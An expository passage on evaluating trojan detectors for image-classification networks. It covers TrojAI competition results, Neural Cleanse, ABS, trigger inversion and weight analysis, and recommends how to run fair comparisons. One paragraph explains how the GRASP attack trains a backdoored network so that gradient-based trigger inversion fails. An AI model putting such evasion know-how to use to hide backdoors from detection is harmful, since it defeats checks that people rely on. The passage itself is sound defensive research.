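Hossain and Oates took the TrojAI networks for their comparisons from the June 2020 round. They report AUROCs of 0.76 for Neural Cleanse and 0.77 for ABS, well below Purdue's 0.91, even though the Purdue group had developed ABS and built its early entries on it. An old method's results with standard settings can therefore understate what its basic idea can achieve. Purdue's later EX-RAY check, which filters out natural features, raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

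The teams also had advantages that a buyer of a single network would lack. They tuned their software on labelled networks from the same round and could submit it repeatedly. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, reconstructs many possible triggers and passes their shapes, colours and success rates to a classifier trained on labelled networks. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of these networks.

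The test team ran the detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on networks from the other rounds to measure how much the teams had specialised. Most detectors did much worse outside their own round. SRI's fourth-round detectors did well in that round but generalised poorly to the two earlier ones. The team that included Purdue got better at generalising, and some of its fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third.

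Inversion results also varied widely between teams. Indiana's entry for August 2020 had a cross-entropy of 6.19, whereas answering 0.5 every time would have given 0.69. Its AUROC of 0.71 shows that it could partly rank the networks, but its probabilities must have been extremely confident and often wrong.

Reese and colleagues attribute the limits of inversion mainly to its assumption that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the features that the network extracts. Inversion has trouble with triggers that adapt to the image, with several triggers for one target label, and with triggers that look like ordinary features of a class. It also needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. An attacker can make the search harder still, as the GRASP attack does. Gradients normally lead to a trigger because a trojaned network reacts gradually to patterns that are close to it, and GRASP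 trains the network so that they no longer do.

Weight analysis is faster than inversion, but its results depend more on how the supplier made the network. It works best on networks fine-tuned from a common public model, while inversion does better on networks trained from scratch. A comparison that uses only one of these kinds of network can therefore favour one approach.

### What a fair comparison would report

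A fair comparison would state which clean images, poisoned data and labelled networks each method received. If labelled networks are available, Neural Cleanse and ABS should be allowed to use them too, for instance to choose the alarm threshold, the maximum trigger size or the number of candidate neurons. Methods that learn from labelled networks should also be tested on networks with triggers, architectures and training recipes that the methods did not encounter in training.

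The test sets would have to be much larger, with about 480 networks per method, to give a study an 80% chance of distinguishing an accuracy of 78% from one of 85% if the results are independent. Fewer may be enough if researchers run all methods on the same networks and publish each method's score for every network. Those scores would also let readers check the results at a threshold chosen in advance. For a buyer, the share of trojans caught at a false alarm rate of, say, 5% is more useful than an AUROC.

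Comparisons should report preparation time, including the time to train any labelled networks, separately from the time to scan one network. A company that checks one download a year and a website that checks thousands a day would then choose different detectors from the same table.

Researchers should also test each baseline on a case it solved in its original paper before using it on new networks. For Neural Cleanse, that could be a small MNIST network with a trojan triggered by a white square on any digit. If the rerun misses that trojan, the fault is probably in the code or the settings, and the baseline's score on harder networks would be weak evidence about the method.
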